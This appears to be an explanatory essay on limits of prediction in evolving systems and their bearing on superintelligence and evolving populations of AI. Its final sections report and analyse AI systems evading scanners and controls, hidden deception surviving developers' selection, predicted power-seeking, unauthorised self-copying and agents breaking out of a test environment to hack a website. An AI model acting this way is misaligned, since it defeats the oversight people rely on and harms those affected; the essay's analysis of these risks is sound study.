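To see why, suppose a program could give the time of the first adaptation, the second, and so on. Anyone could then describe the millionth adapted state using only that program, the system's rules and the number 1,000,000. For any other adapted state, only the number would change. Infinitely many numbers have almost no pattern, so they add almost nothing to sophistication. The system's complexity would therefore keep falling back to nearly the same low level, which can't happen in strong open-ended evolution.

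Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every suitable measure, but they have proved it for only three. They left open whether it holds for logical depth, which measures the time a program of nearly minimal length takes to produce an object, and noted that a known method for generating deep objects seems to contradict the conjecture.

The definition may also exclude too much. A review of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' paper objects that evolution doesn't always favour complexity, since organisms may become simpler or stay much the same for long periods. Tierra's first parasites, for instance, were about half as long as their ancestor.

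A harder problem is finding a system that fits the theorem. The theorem is about computable systems, but the paper's only example isn't computable. That example is based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which programs evolve to produce ever larger numbers, and running it requires knowing which programs halt.

Strong open-ended evolution may be impossible in any computable system, including Tierra and Avida. A forecaster could run such a system together with its environment and, for every moment, try all the programs short enough to count as evidence of adaptation. By running these programs in rounds, as in the toy model, the forecaster would eventually find as many adapted times as they liked. But Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also conclude that, under strong open-ended evolution, no program can produce infinitely many of those times. So no computable system can have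 strong open-ended evolution if every moment that fits the definition of adaptation counts.

### Looking for a link in simulated networks

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, first released in December 2025, reports an experimental search for a link. A random Boolean network is a set of on-off switches in which each switch's next setting depends on a few of the others. Biologists use such networks as simple models of genes that turn one another on and off. The researchers generated 1,000 networks of 100 switches at each of 18 levels of connectivity and ran each network for a million steps.

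An ordinary network of this kind settles into one repeating cycle. The researchers added features that they consider close to undecidability, such as occasional switches between sets of rules, rules that contain contradictions, and rules that apply only in certain contexts. To score each run, they multiplied the length of every repeating cycle by the time the network spent in it, added up the results, and divided the total by the square of the number of steps in the run.

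When all the switches updated together, networks with few connections scored highest if they occasionally changed rules, while densely connected networks scored highest with context-dependent rules. When the researchers made the wiring uneven and updated randomly chosen switches at each step, networks that occasionally changed rules scored almost nothing. Networks whose rules constantly mutated at random did badly in both cases.

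These results are weak evidence about undecidability. A network of 100 switches has a finite number of states, about 10^30, so whether it can reach a given state is decidable even with the added features. The score is also a doubtful measure of novelty. Its formula gives 0.05 both to a network that spends 1,000 steps in a single 50-step cycle and to one that spends 200 steps in each of five different 50-step cycles.

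The researchers also scored cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to fixed rules about their neighbours. Rules 90 and 150, which have a simple algebraic structure, scored highly even though mathematicians have shortcuts for calculating their behaviour. The researchers present the score as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, and note that it doesn't capture evolution in which new kinds of parts appear.

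### Computational irreducibility

Shortcuts can make a long forecast easy. The toy formula for pseudo-random numbers, for example, produces all 16 possible numbers before repeating. A million is a multiple of 16, so with seed 1 the millionth number must be 1, and we can know this without calculating the 999,999 before it.

In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its result takes almost as many steps as the process itself. Even a forecaster who knew everything about such a process would have to work through those steps, whereas forecasts of chaotic systems fail because of small gaps in the forecaster's knowledge.

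Irreducibility also differs from undecidability. A computer can always find out what a pattern will look like after a million steps by running them, and irreducibility means only that there is no much quicker way. Asking whether a pattern will ever die out sets no limit on the number of steps, so running the rule may never answer the question. In one of Wolfram's cellular automata, running the rule for 36 steps is enough to find the answer, but no general method works for all such patterns.

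A forecaster can still run a copy of an irreducible process on a faster computer, although the physicist David Wolpert has shown that predictors inside the world they predict face further limits. Greater intelligence would help to build the faster computer, but it couldn't find a shortcut formula, because an irreducible process has none.

It is much less certain how common irreducibility is. Wolfram argues that nearly all behaviour that isn't obviously simple is irreducible, but he bases this on an unproved general principle. For individual examples, the usual evidence is that no one has found a shortcut, which doesn't prove that none exists.

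Wolfram has applied the idea to evolution. His *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a model in which the rules of a cellular automaton act as genes and the pattern it produces acts as the body. The computer changes the rules at random, one point at a time, and keeps each change unless it lowers fitness, which might be how long the pattern lasts before dying out. His *Foundations of Biological Evolution* calls irreducibility, not selection, the "dominant force" in the results.

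Irreducibility may well explain why the patterns are so hard to foresee, but the direction of evolution in this model comes from selection. The computer rejects every change that would lower fitness, so we can predict with certainty from the rules that fitness will never fall.

### Kauffman's unlistable uses

Day and Wolfram both start from a complete description of the possible states. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that no such description can exist for life, even in principle.

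Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, contrasts living things with seven balls on a billiard table. Before any ball moves, the table's edges determine every position a ball could occupy, so a physicist can say what all the possibilities are even if the balls move chaotically. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) makes the same point with 10,000 coin tosses. Nobody could see every possible sequence, but anyone can work out that there are 2^10,000 of them and that a fair coin makes them equally likely.

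It is hard to list every use of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or stab someone. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Kauffman also tells a story about the invention of the tractor, in which the heavy engine broke one chassis after another until an engineer realised that the engine block was rigid enough to be the chassis.

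Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, build an argument on examples like these:

1. The uses of an object have no definite number and, unlike whole numbers, no natural order. No procedure can therefore list them all.
2. Evolution keeps finding new uses for the parts of living things, as when lungs became swim bladders.
3. A new use can affect survival, so a full theory of evolution would have to include it among its variables.
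4. Nobody can write equations for variables that they can't name in advance, so no law determines the course of evolution.

New forms also create further possibilities. Kauffman calls whatever is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once there were fish with lungs, but not when all life was single-celled. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary unpredictability. If Kauffman is right, the results of evolution are not only unpredictable but "unprestatable", because nobody can say beforehand what the possibilities are.

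Kauffman has since extended the argument to mathematics. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), he and Roli claim that set theory can't describe the opportunities that organisms find in their surroundings. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) supports this claim by arguing that two sets are equal if they have the same members, but nobody can prove that the uses of an engine block are the same as the uses of a screwdriver. The paper concludes that we can't use any mathematics based on set theory to deduce how life will evolve.

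That conclusion doesn't follow. Mathematicians often study sets that no procedure can list, such as the set of programs that never halt, and set theory can handle them. They also often can't prove that two sets are equal, but they can still reason about those sets.

### Are the possibilities already there?

The main reply to Kauffman is that every possibility already exists in a vast space, and evolution only reaches parts of it that nothing had reached before. The review of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' paper describes novelty in this view as "revealed, not created".

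This reply exposes a weakness in the first step of the argument. A computer could list every string of 1,000 characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10^1,477 of them. Nearly all are nonsense, but the list contains every use of a screwdriver that can be described in 1,000 characters, including the fishing business. So descriptions of uses can be ordered even if the uses themselves have no natural order. The computer would still lack a procedure for picking out the uses that would work, in circumstances that may not exist yet.

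Kauffman's own calculations rely on a list of this kind. To show how little of what is possible has ever existed, Kauffman calculates that making every possible protein of 200 amino acids just once would take 10^39 times the lifetime of the universe. This calculation requires knowing what all the possible proteins of that length are.

Tierra is a useful test because its possibilities are completely known. With 32 instructions, there are about 10^120 possible programs of 80 instructions, and Ray could in principle have described all of them before the first run. A similar list of 45-instruction programs would have included the parasite. But no list of programs shows which ones are parasites, because that depends on which other programs are nearby.

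A forecaster with Tierra's random seed could have found the parasites by running a copy of the program, without having thought of them beforehand. Kauffman's argument is stronger against someone trying to write a theory of Tierra in terms of hosts, parasites and cheaters before any of them exist.

Longo and colleagues would answer that biology needs a theory like that, since selection acts on what organisms can do and not on the positions of their particles. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* makes this disagreement more precise. It treats a large-scale description as a way of sorting a fixed set of detailed states into groups. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975. So even the possible large-scale descriptions of a finite system can all be listed, but the list doesn't show which description will turn out to be useful.

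Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, have tried to describe the expansion mathematically, using the theory of computation to model major changes such as the origin of cells with a nucleus. They suggest that any system for encoding information, such as the genetic code, leaves out some things that could exist in the organism's surroundings, and that major changes happen when life acquires a way to encode more of them. This is a conjecture, but they use the kind of mathematics that Kauffman thinks can't apply.

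Some odds can also be estimated without a list of the possible outcomes. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) discusses a model of novelty based on the adjacent possible. In one form of the model, someone draws coloured balls from an urn and adds balls of new colours whenever a colour comes up for the first time. The number of different colours drawn is predicted to grow as a power of the number of draws. If that power is one half, a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours, so someone who has seen 100 colours in the first 10,000 draws can expect about 1,000 after a million, without being able to name any of the other 900.

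## The dispute over whether a superintelligence could foresee more

People who agree that forecasting has limits still disagree about how much those limits would matter to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos would make many of such a system's predictions unreliable, even if it had as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow.

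### Low ceilings

How much extra intelligence helps depends on the task. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares three games. In tic-tac-toe, most children learn to force a draw, so nobody can play much better than that. In chess, the best computers have been stronger than the best people since 1997, so human play was well below the limit. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that depends on where the ball will be after a dozen bounces. A superintelligence could beat a person at pinball only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table.

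Heninger and Johnson say that a task like long-range pinball prediction has a "low ceiling". Their proof assumes that errors grow exponentially and that some starting error cannot be removed. Chaos accounts only for the growth, but the ceiling comes from the smallest possible error, such as the one quantum theory imposes on a pinball.

They accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than we do. But in some systems the statistics change unpredictably, and others can settle into very different patterns depending on how they start. Evolution can do both. For example, once bacteria in one of Lenski's flasks could live on citrate, the odds of what would evolve next in that flask changed.

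Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts puts their Lyapunov time at less than a second in most cases. If a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon behave differently from the original, so a superintelligence couldn't test thousands of sentences on a simulated person and pick one that was certain to work. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic-scale uncertainty. Manipulation also requires much less than exact prediction. A fraudster who emails a million people can count on some replies without knowing who will send them.

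### Quantum chance and long-term plans

An older argument, made in The Conversation, starts from quantum chance. To solve problems, an intelligence must predict what will happen. If the universe is random below a certain level of detail, a growing intelligence's predictions will eventually stop improving, so it can't keep growing until it takes over the world.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because predictions might stop improving only at a level far above human ability. Quantum chance also has little effect on much of what people want to predict. If an average of a million atoms decay each second in a lump of radioactive material, the actual number typically varies by about a thousand, or 0.1 per cent, although nobody can predict which atoms will decay.

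The same article suggests that a superintelligence might discover hidden variables that determine quantum events. Bell's theorem allows some, such as those in Bohm's theory, but they wouldn't improve the forecasts of anyone inside the world.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to outdo people at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. But they doubt it would have a large advantage in planning a company's next ten years, because the outcome depends on too many unpredictable people and events. They also think a long-term planning AI would have to compete with people who have AI engineers and advisers of their own.

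A forecasting advantage can disappear as forecasts reach further ahead. Suppose errors about a market grow tenfold every month. A person starts with an error of 1 per cent of the largest acceptable error, and a machine starts with 0.001 per cent. The person's forecast fails after two months and the machine's after five. Both can forecast one month ahead, only the machine can forecast four months ahead, and neither can forecast a year ahead.

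As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests taken when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, even though the executives earned three times as much. AI Impacts replies that companies may be trading some intelligence for other skills, such as charisma, which would produce the same figures. Differences among people may also be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

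AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the value of extra intelligence, but thinks Barak and Edelman haven't shown that the value falls close to zero. Small advantages can add up, as they do for a casino. Suppose a company faces 1,000 separate yes-or-no decisions, and a human boss has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right while an AI has a 55 per cent chance. Any single success could be luck, but about 99 per cent of the time the AI would get more decisions right overall than the human. Barak and Edelman present their claims only as more likely true than false.

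### Room for improvement elsewhere

Critics objected that Heninger and Johnson's article combined two separate questions, since a superintelligence could fall short of omniscience and still be far better than people at almost everything. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks could be done much better than people do them.

Critics also objected that arguments from chaos would rule out successful human planning too, yet people living in the same chaotic world plan well enough to reach the Moon. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which would leave human science almost nothing to discover.

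Evolution experiments suggest that some regularities are still undiscovered. A better model of *Pseudomonas* cells, for example, might have predicted that mutants of the gene *wspF* would compete badly in a new species.

### Planning around unpredictable events

AI Impacts describes a kind of story people sometimes tell about superintelligence, in which an AI shut in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because somewhere in the chain an event will depend on something chaotic.

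A sensible planner would choose a plan that doesn't require knowing which cell will mutate. Suppose someone needs bacteria that can live on citrate. In Blount's first set of replays, 4 of 72 produced new citrate users, or 1 in 18. At that rate, a planner who ran 53 replays would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, because (17/18)^53 is about 0.05. Weekly transfers would probably work sooner, and adding an active copy of *citT* to a suitable strain would avoid most of the waiting.

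This approach suits a planner who wants a known result and can tolerate failed attempts. It is less useful for predicting what an open-ended system will produce next, since nobody can choose a safer route to a result they can't yet describe. It also helps less when there is only one attempt, as with the evolution of influenza outside the laboratory.

In some contests, no strategy can raise the chance of winning above a fixed limit. If someone uses radioactive decay to choose between rock, paper and scissors with equal odds, a superintelligence could decline to play, but if it plays, it will win a third of the rounds in the long run, the same as anyone else.

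### Control without long-range prediction

A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically. But it can stand upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. By the standard theory, about 30 vibrations per second are enough for two light rods, each 10 centimetres long with the same weight at its end, if the pivot moves 1 centimetre either side of its middle position. The operator doesn't need to know how the pendulum would otherwise have swung.

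Other systems need repeated correction. If errors grow tenfold every day, an error of 1 unit becomes a million units in six days. But if an operator measures the system daily and returns it to within 1 unit of its target, the error never exceeds 10 units. The operator needs to forecast only one day ahead, but also needs good measurements and enough power to make the correction. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day.

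In an evolving system, control means setting the variation, the selection or the copying:

| What people control | Example | What they can predict | What they still can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Add an active *citT* gene to a suitable strain | Some growth on citrate | Which later mutations will improve it |
| Selection | Leave the bacteria little to eat except citrate | Citrate use will probably evolve within weeks | Which cell's descendants will take over |
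| Copying | Restart the flask from its frozen ancestor every week | Very little lasting change | Which mutations will appear in between |

Restarting the population every week is the closest equivalent to holding a pendulum upright, because each restart removes new mutants before they spread far. Lenski's bacteria, transferred daily, go through about 46 generations in a week. In that time, a mutant with a 1 per cent advantage becomes about 1.6 times as common, so one that starts at one cell in a million reaches only 1.6 in a million before the restart.

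Weekly restarts also prevent evolution from producing anything lasting. An experimenter who wants new forms has to let changes accumulate, and that makes the result harder to predict.

Unlike a pendulum, a population can also adapt to the methods people use to control it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and evolving programs exploit loopholes in how people score them. Even a very intelligent controller would need to notice such changes before they spread.

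### A predictor inside the world it predicts

The physicist David Wolpert proved that a predictor faces another limit because it is part of the world. According to Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the proof assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and allows the predictor unlimited computing power. Wolpert's *An Incompleteness Theorem for Calculating the Future* states that no computer can correctly predict every physical system in advance, even if the computer is infinitely fast and the systems are finite, follow pre-quantum physics and aren't chaotic.

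A lamp is enough to show the idea. Suppose a machine must display by 11.59 whether the lamp will be on or off at noon. An electrician has connected the lamp to the display so that it does the opposite:

- If the display reads "on", the lamp will be off at noon.
- If the display reads "off", the lamp will be on at noon.

The machine may know the wiring perfectly and be able to work out what would follow from each answer, but neither answer is correct.

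Another machine, with no connection to the lamp, could predict both the display and the lamp. An electrician could then connect a new lamp to contradict that machine. In this simple form, the argument shows that each machine has a lamp it can't predict, but not that any particular lamp is unpredictable to every machine. It also doesn't rule out a machine that predicts everything that doesn't depend on its own answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that the idea that a predictor is constrained by its place in the universe "always seemed pretty obvious to me", though he thought it could be useful to spell out the assumptions.

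A prediction about a flask of bacteria can defeat itself only if it affects what happens in the flask. Suppose a machine must name which of two strains will win, and a biologist always throws away the strain it names. Neither answer can be right. If the biologist throws away the other strain instead, either answer will be right, because only the named strain is left.

### Theorems, physical laws and conjectures

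Limits on prediction differ in how secure they are:

| Kind of limit | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No machine can predict a lamp that always contradicts it | Nothing, if the proof is correct and its assumptions hold |
| Physical law | Nobody can predict when a radium atom will decay | New physics |
| Conjecture about difficulty | No fast method exists for a certain kind of puzzle | A cleverer method |

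Many practical limits on prediction combine mathematics, physical theory and assumptions about the system. The limit on predicting a pinball's path depends on geometry, quantum theory and the assumption that the ball never slows down, but a real ball does. Day's theorem about evolution is mathematically sound, but it assumes infinitely many possible states.

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines chaos theory with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concludes that a forecaster can't, in general, calculate how far ahead it can predict. Ganguly acknowledges that the argument is a sketch, not a complete proof.

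People often conjecture that a problem is hard because attempts to find a faster method have failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives such failures as one reason people believed two of these conjectures, but notes that this is "not mathematical evidence".

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a conjecture of this kind. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause. A forecaster could turn some questions about evolving systems into such puzzles, for example whether any starting pattern of gene switches leads to a given pattern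 ten steps later.

With n variables there are 2^n settings, so 30 variables give about a billion, and each extra variable doubles the number. Cleverer methods don't need to try them all. But if ETH is true, the time any method takes must still grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where c is a fixed number above zero, so each extra variable would multiply the time by at least a fixed factor.

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies independently proved this false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). An OpenAI model found another. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main part of its running time is 2 raised to a power that grows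 no faster than a fixed multiple of:

n × log(log n) / √(log n)

As n increases, log(log n) / √(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero, so it falls below any fixed c. Both companies checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Two computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the announcements.

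The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.5 when n is 2^256, or about 10^77. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat existing 3-SAT programs. A supposed limit can therefore be disproved without making any real forecast easier.

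Many other limits survived. The new algorithm doesn't speed up the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Fortnow also points out that results derived from ETH may still be true, although they have lost that support. AI also can't settle every question it is given. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, but these were less than 10 per cent of the problems it had given its AI, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

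AI has also proved a suspected limit. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in roughly n^2.25 steps. In November it proved that any method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be the limit, but writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that "it never occurred to me" that anyone would prove it. The theorem doesn't cover methods that work directly on a computer's 0s and 1s.

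Wolfram's claim that most complex behaviour is computationally irreducible is still a conjecture. A superintelligence might find a shortcut through a model of evolution that seems to have none, or it might prove that no shortcut exists.

### AI forecasters and human experts

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The human team won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The human team had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten people still each beat every AI system in the summer.

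Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

A tie between people and AI doesn't show that either has reached a ceiling. Consider the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better. It squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster says 70 per cent for many events, and 70 per cent of them happen. The average score is:

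0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60 per cent every time scores 0.22, only slightly worse, while one who could tell beforehand which events would happen would score 0. Two forecasters who both score 0.21 may have reached the limit, or both may lack a fact that a third could find. There would be better evidence of a limit if the scores of increasingly capable systems, given more and more information, levelled off at the same value.

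The tests also leave out some questions a planner would ask. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that researchers still need to learn how well AI handles conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to check because only one party wins, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the other had won.

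Evolution experiments avoid that problem because biologists can test both possibilities. They could give people and AI systems the same information about a frozen population and ask for the odds of each result if the population gets its usual food and if it gets a new one. They could run a hundred replays with each food. If 30 of a hundred tubes grew a mat, the best single forecast for all of them would have been 30 per cent, with a Brier score of 0.21. A superintelligence could beat that score only by finding differences between the tubes that affected which ones grew a mat.

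## Evolving populations of AI systems: what can be predicted about them

AI systems may become an evolving population, and researchers disagree about where that would lead. Some expect AI to become selfish and hard to get rid of. Others expect it to remain much as people breed it to be, and a few expect it eventually to make the Earth uninhabitable. Many of these researchers also stress how unpredictable evolution is, so it isn't obvious that they can make such forecasts.

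### What AI systems need in order to evolve

Like anything else, AI systems can evolve if they are copied, the copies vary in ways that are inherited, and some copies spread more widely than others. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that such "evolvable AI" may soon emerge.

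Software is easy to copy, but the source of variation is less clear. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich ask whether it would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. A cell copying its DNA initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, while a computer can copy an enormous file perfectly. Most variation would therefore probably come from people or AI systems that train a model further, merge it with another or rewrite its instructions.

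Software can also borrow from unrelated software. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection because it tangles lines of descent. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria, and suggests that an AI system could find and add the code it needs to survive. The bacterial example is more convincing than the tangled-descent argument, since gene sharing has not stopped antibiotics from selecting for resistance.

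The evolving unit may be larger than the AI model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over into later versions.
- Something changes them, such as further training or the system's own rewriting.
- Some versions do better than others, for example at earning rewards, holding users' attention or evading controls.
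- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

Natural selection may not require copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that a population can change through natural selection even if none of its members reproduces. For example, some long-running AI agents might outlast others. The main predictions about AI, however, concern systems that copy themselves or that people copy.

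### Breeders and ecosystems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known prediction in 2023. In Boudry and Friederich's account, he argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. He also argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and that cooperation evolves only in special circumstances that probably won't apply to advanced AI. Competition would also push companies and governments to hand decisions to whichever AI agents work best. Hendrycks expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

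Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a more conditional prediction. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect selfish copying in an ecosystem to lead reliably to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.

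Experiments with digital organisms support part of this. Ray's Tierra produced parasites and cheaters that he had not designed. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started simulations with a hand-designed program that copied others. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and spread because they took less time to copy. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* suggests that digital and natural evolution keep producing the same kinds of interaction because only a limited set is possible.

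Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect attempts to control AI systems to select for those that escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to antibiotic and pesticide resistance.

A simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose each copy of a program makes ten new copies a day and then stops working. A scanner deletes 95 per cent of the ordinary copies, but only 80 per cent of a slightly different, evasive kind. On average, an ordinary copy leaves 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 survivors and an evasive one leaves 10 × 0.2 = 2. If there are a million ordinary copies and one evasive copy at the start, the average numbers are:

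| Day | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 32 |
| 10 | 977 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

For the first week, anyone counting copies would think the scanner was working. Chance could still wipe out the evasive kind while it was rare, so the calculation predicts only the likely direction of change.

The three researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute and complete, but a scanner that misses some copies can be enough if no variant leaves more than one survivor on average. If the scanner deleted 92 per cent of evasive copies, for example, each would leave an average of only 0.8 survivors. The evasive kind would make up a growing share of the population, but both kinds would die out. The danger is that a variant that leaves more survivors appears before then.

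Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect control to erode even in the breeder scenario. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect people's ability to control the animals. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what lets people control animals. The three researchers don't think an AI system must be as intelligent as a person to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

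### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions cover breeding as well as natural selection. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament, and differ in how many puppies they have, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient. Hendrycks establishes that AI will evolve in this broad sense, but the selfishness he predicts would follow only if nobody were choosing which systems get to spread.

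Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and say it "goes feral" if it escapes that control. Companies currently decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI must be safe, since an army could breed AI for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting. They agree with Hendrycks that truly feral AI could be a grave danger.

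They also deny that market competition must favour dangerous products. Airlines compete, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators care about safety. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. But breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. Some of their experiments went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but the breeders were still directing the selection.

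The PNAS paper objects that this picture assumes one breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a published AI model, and later users may select for different traits, such as holding people's attention or getting past filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred crops and dogs without central control, and that their varied tastes produced many breeds. If criminals breed AI to get past filters, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions.

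That is a fair point about blame, but it matters less to a forecaster. If spammers keep whichever programs get past filters, programs will get better at evasion, whether or not anyone calls the process breeding. A forecaster needs to know which traits help a program spread, and this is harder to find out when there are many breeders with different aims.

Boudry also doubts that selecting for intelligence erodes control. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that a system can become more skilled at a task without trying to escape. It is weaker evidence about AI agents that write software and use the internet, because those abilities, unlike skill at chess, could directly help them escape.

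### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a PNAS commentary, accepting that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but calling the warning about how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, and tests may miss rare disasters.

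For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand tests would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want*, concedes the risk but notes that dog breeders, too, could judge only by appearance and behaviour. Neither point is a reason to expect the fault to become more common over generations. Breeders can't select against a fault that tests don't detect, but they don't select for it either, unless it accompanies something they want. Müller and colleagues think this may happen, because there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control.

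They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that it can arise from training and give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry says that language models only reproduce the patterns of deceptive people in their training text, and gain nothing from deceiving people. In nature, by contrast, a moth's deceptive wing pattern helps the genes behind it to spread.

Selection doesn't require a motive, however. If developers retrain every model they catch deceiving them and keep the rest, they select against deception they can detect, while the deception they can't detect survives, as the evasive programs survived the scanner. Whether this hidden deception then increases depends on how much each new model inherits from the last. Boudry and Friederich point out that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers successfully selecting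 against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

Müller and colleagues offer more direct evidence that escape is possible. They cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or did so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this self-copying did not result from evolution, but it matters because it is one of the conditions for evolution outside human control. A reader of Boudry's essay added that agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

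In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people already knew every conceivable route by which a new animal disease could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic, and nobody could have predicted the mutations that made the new virus so successful.

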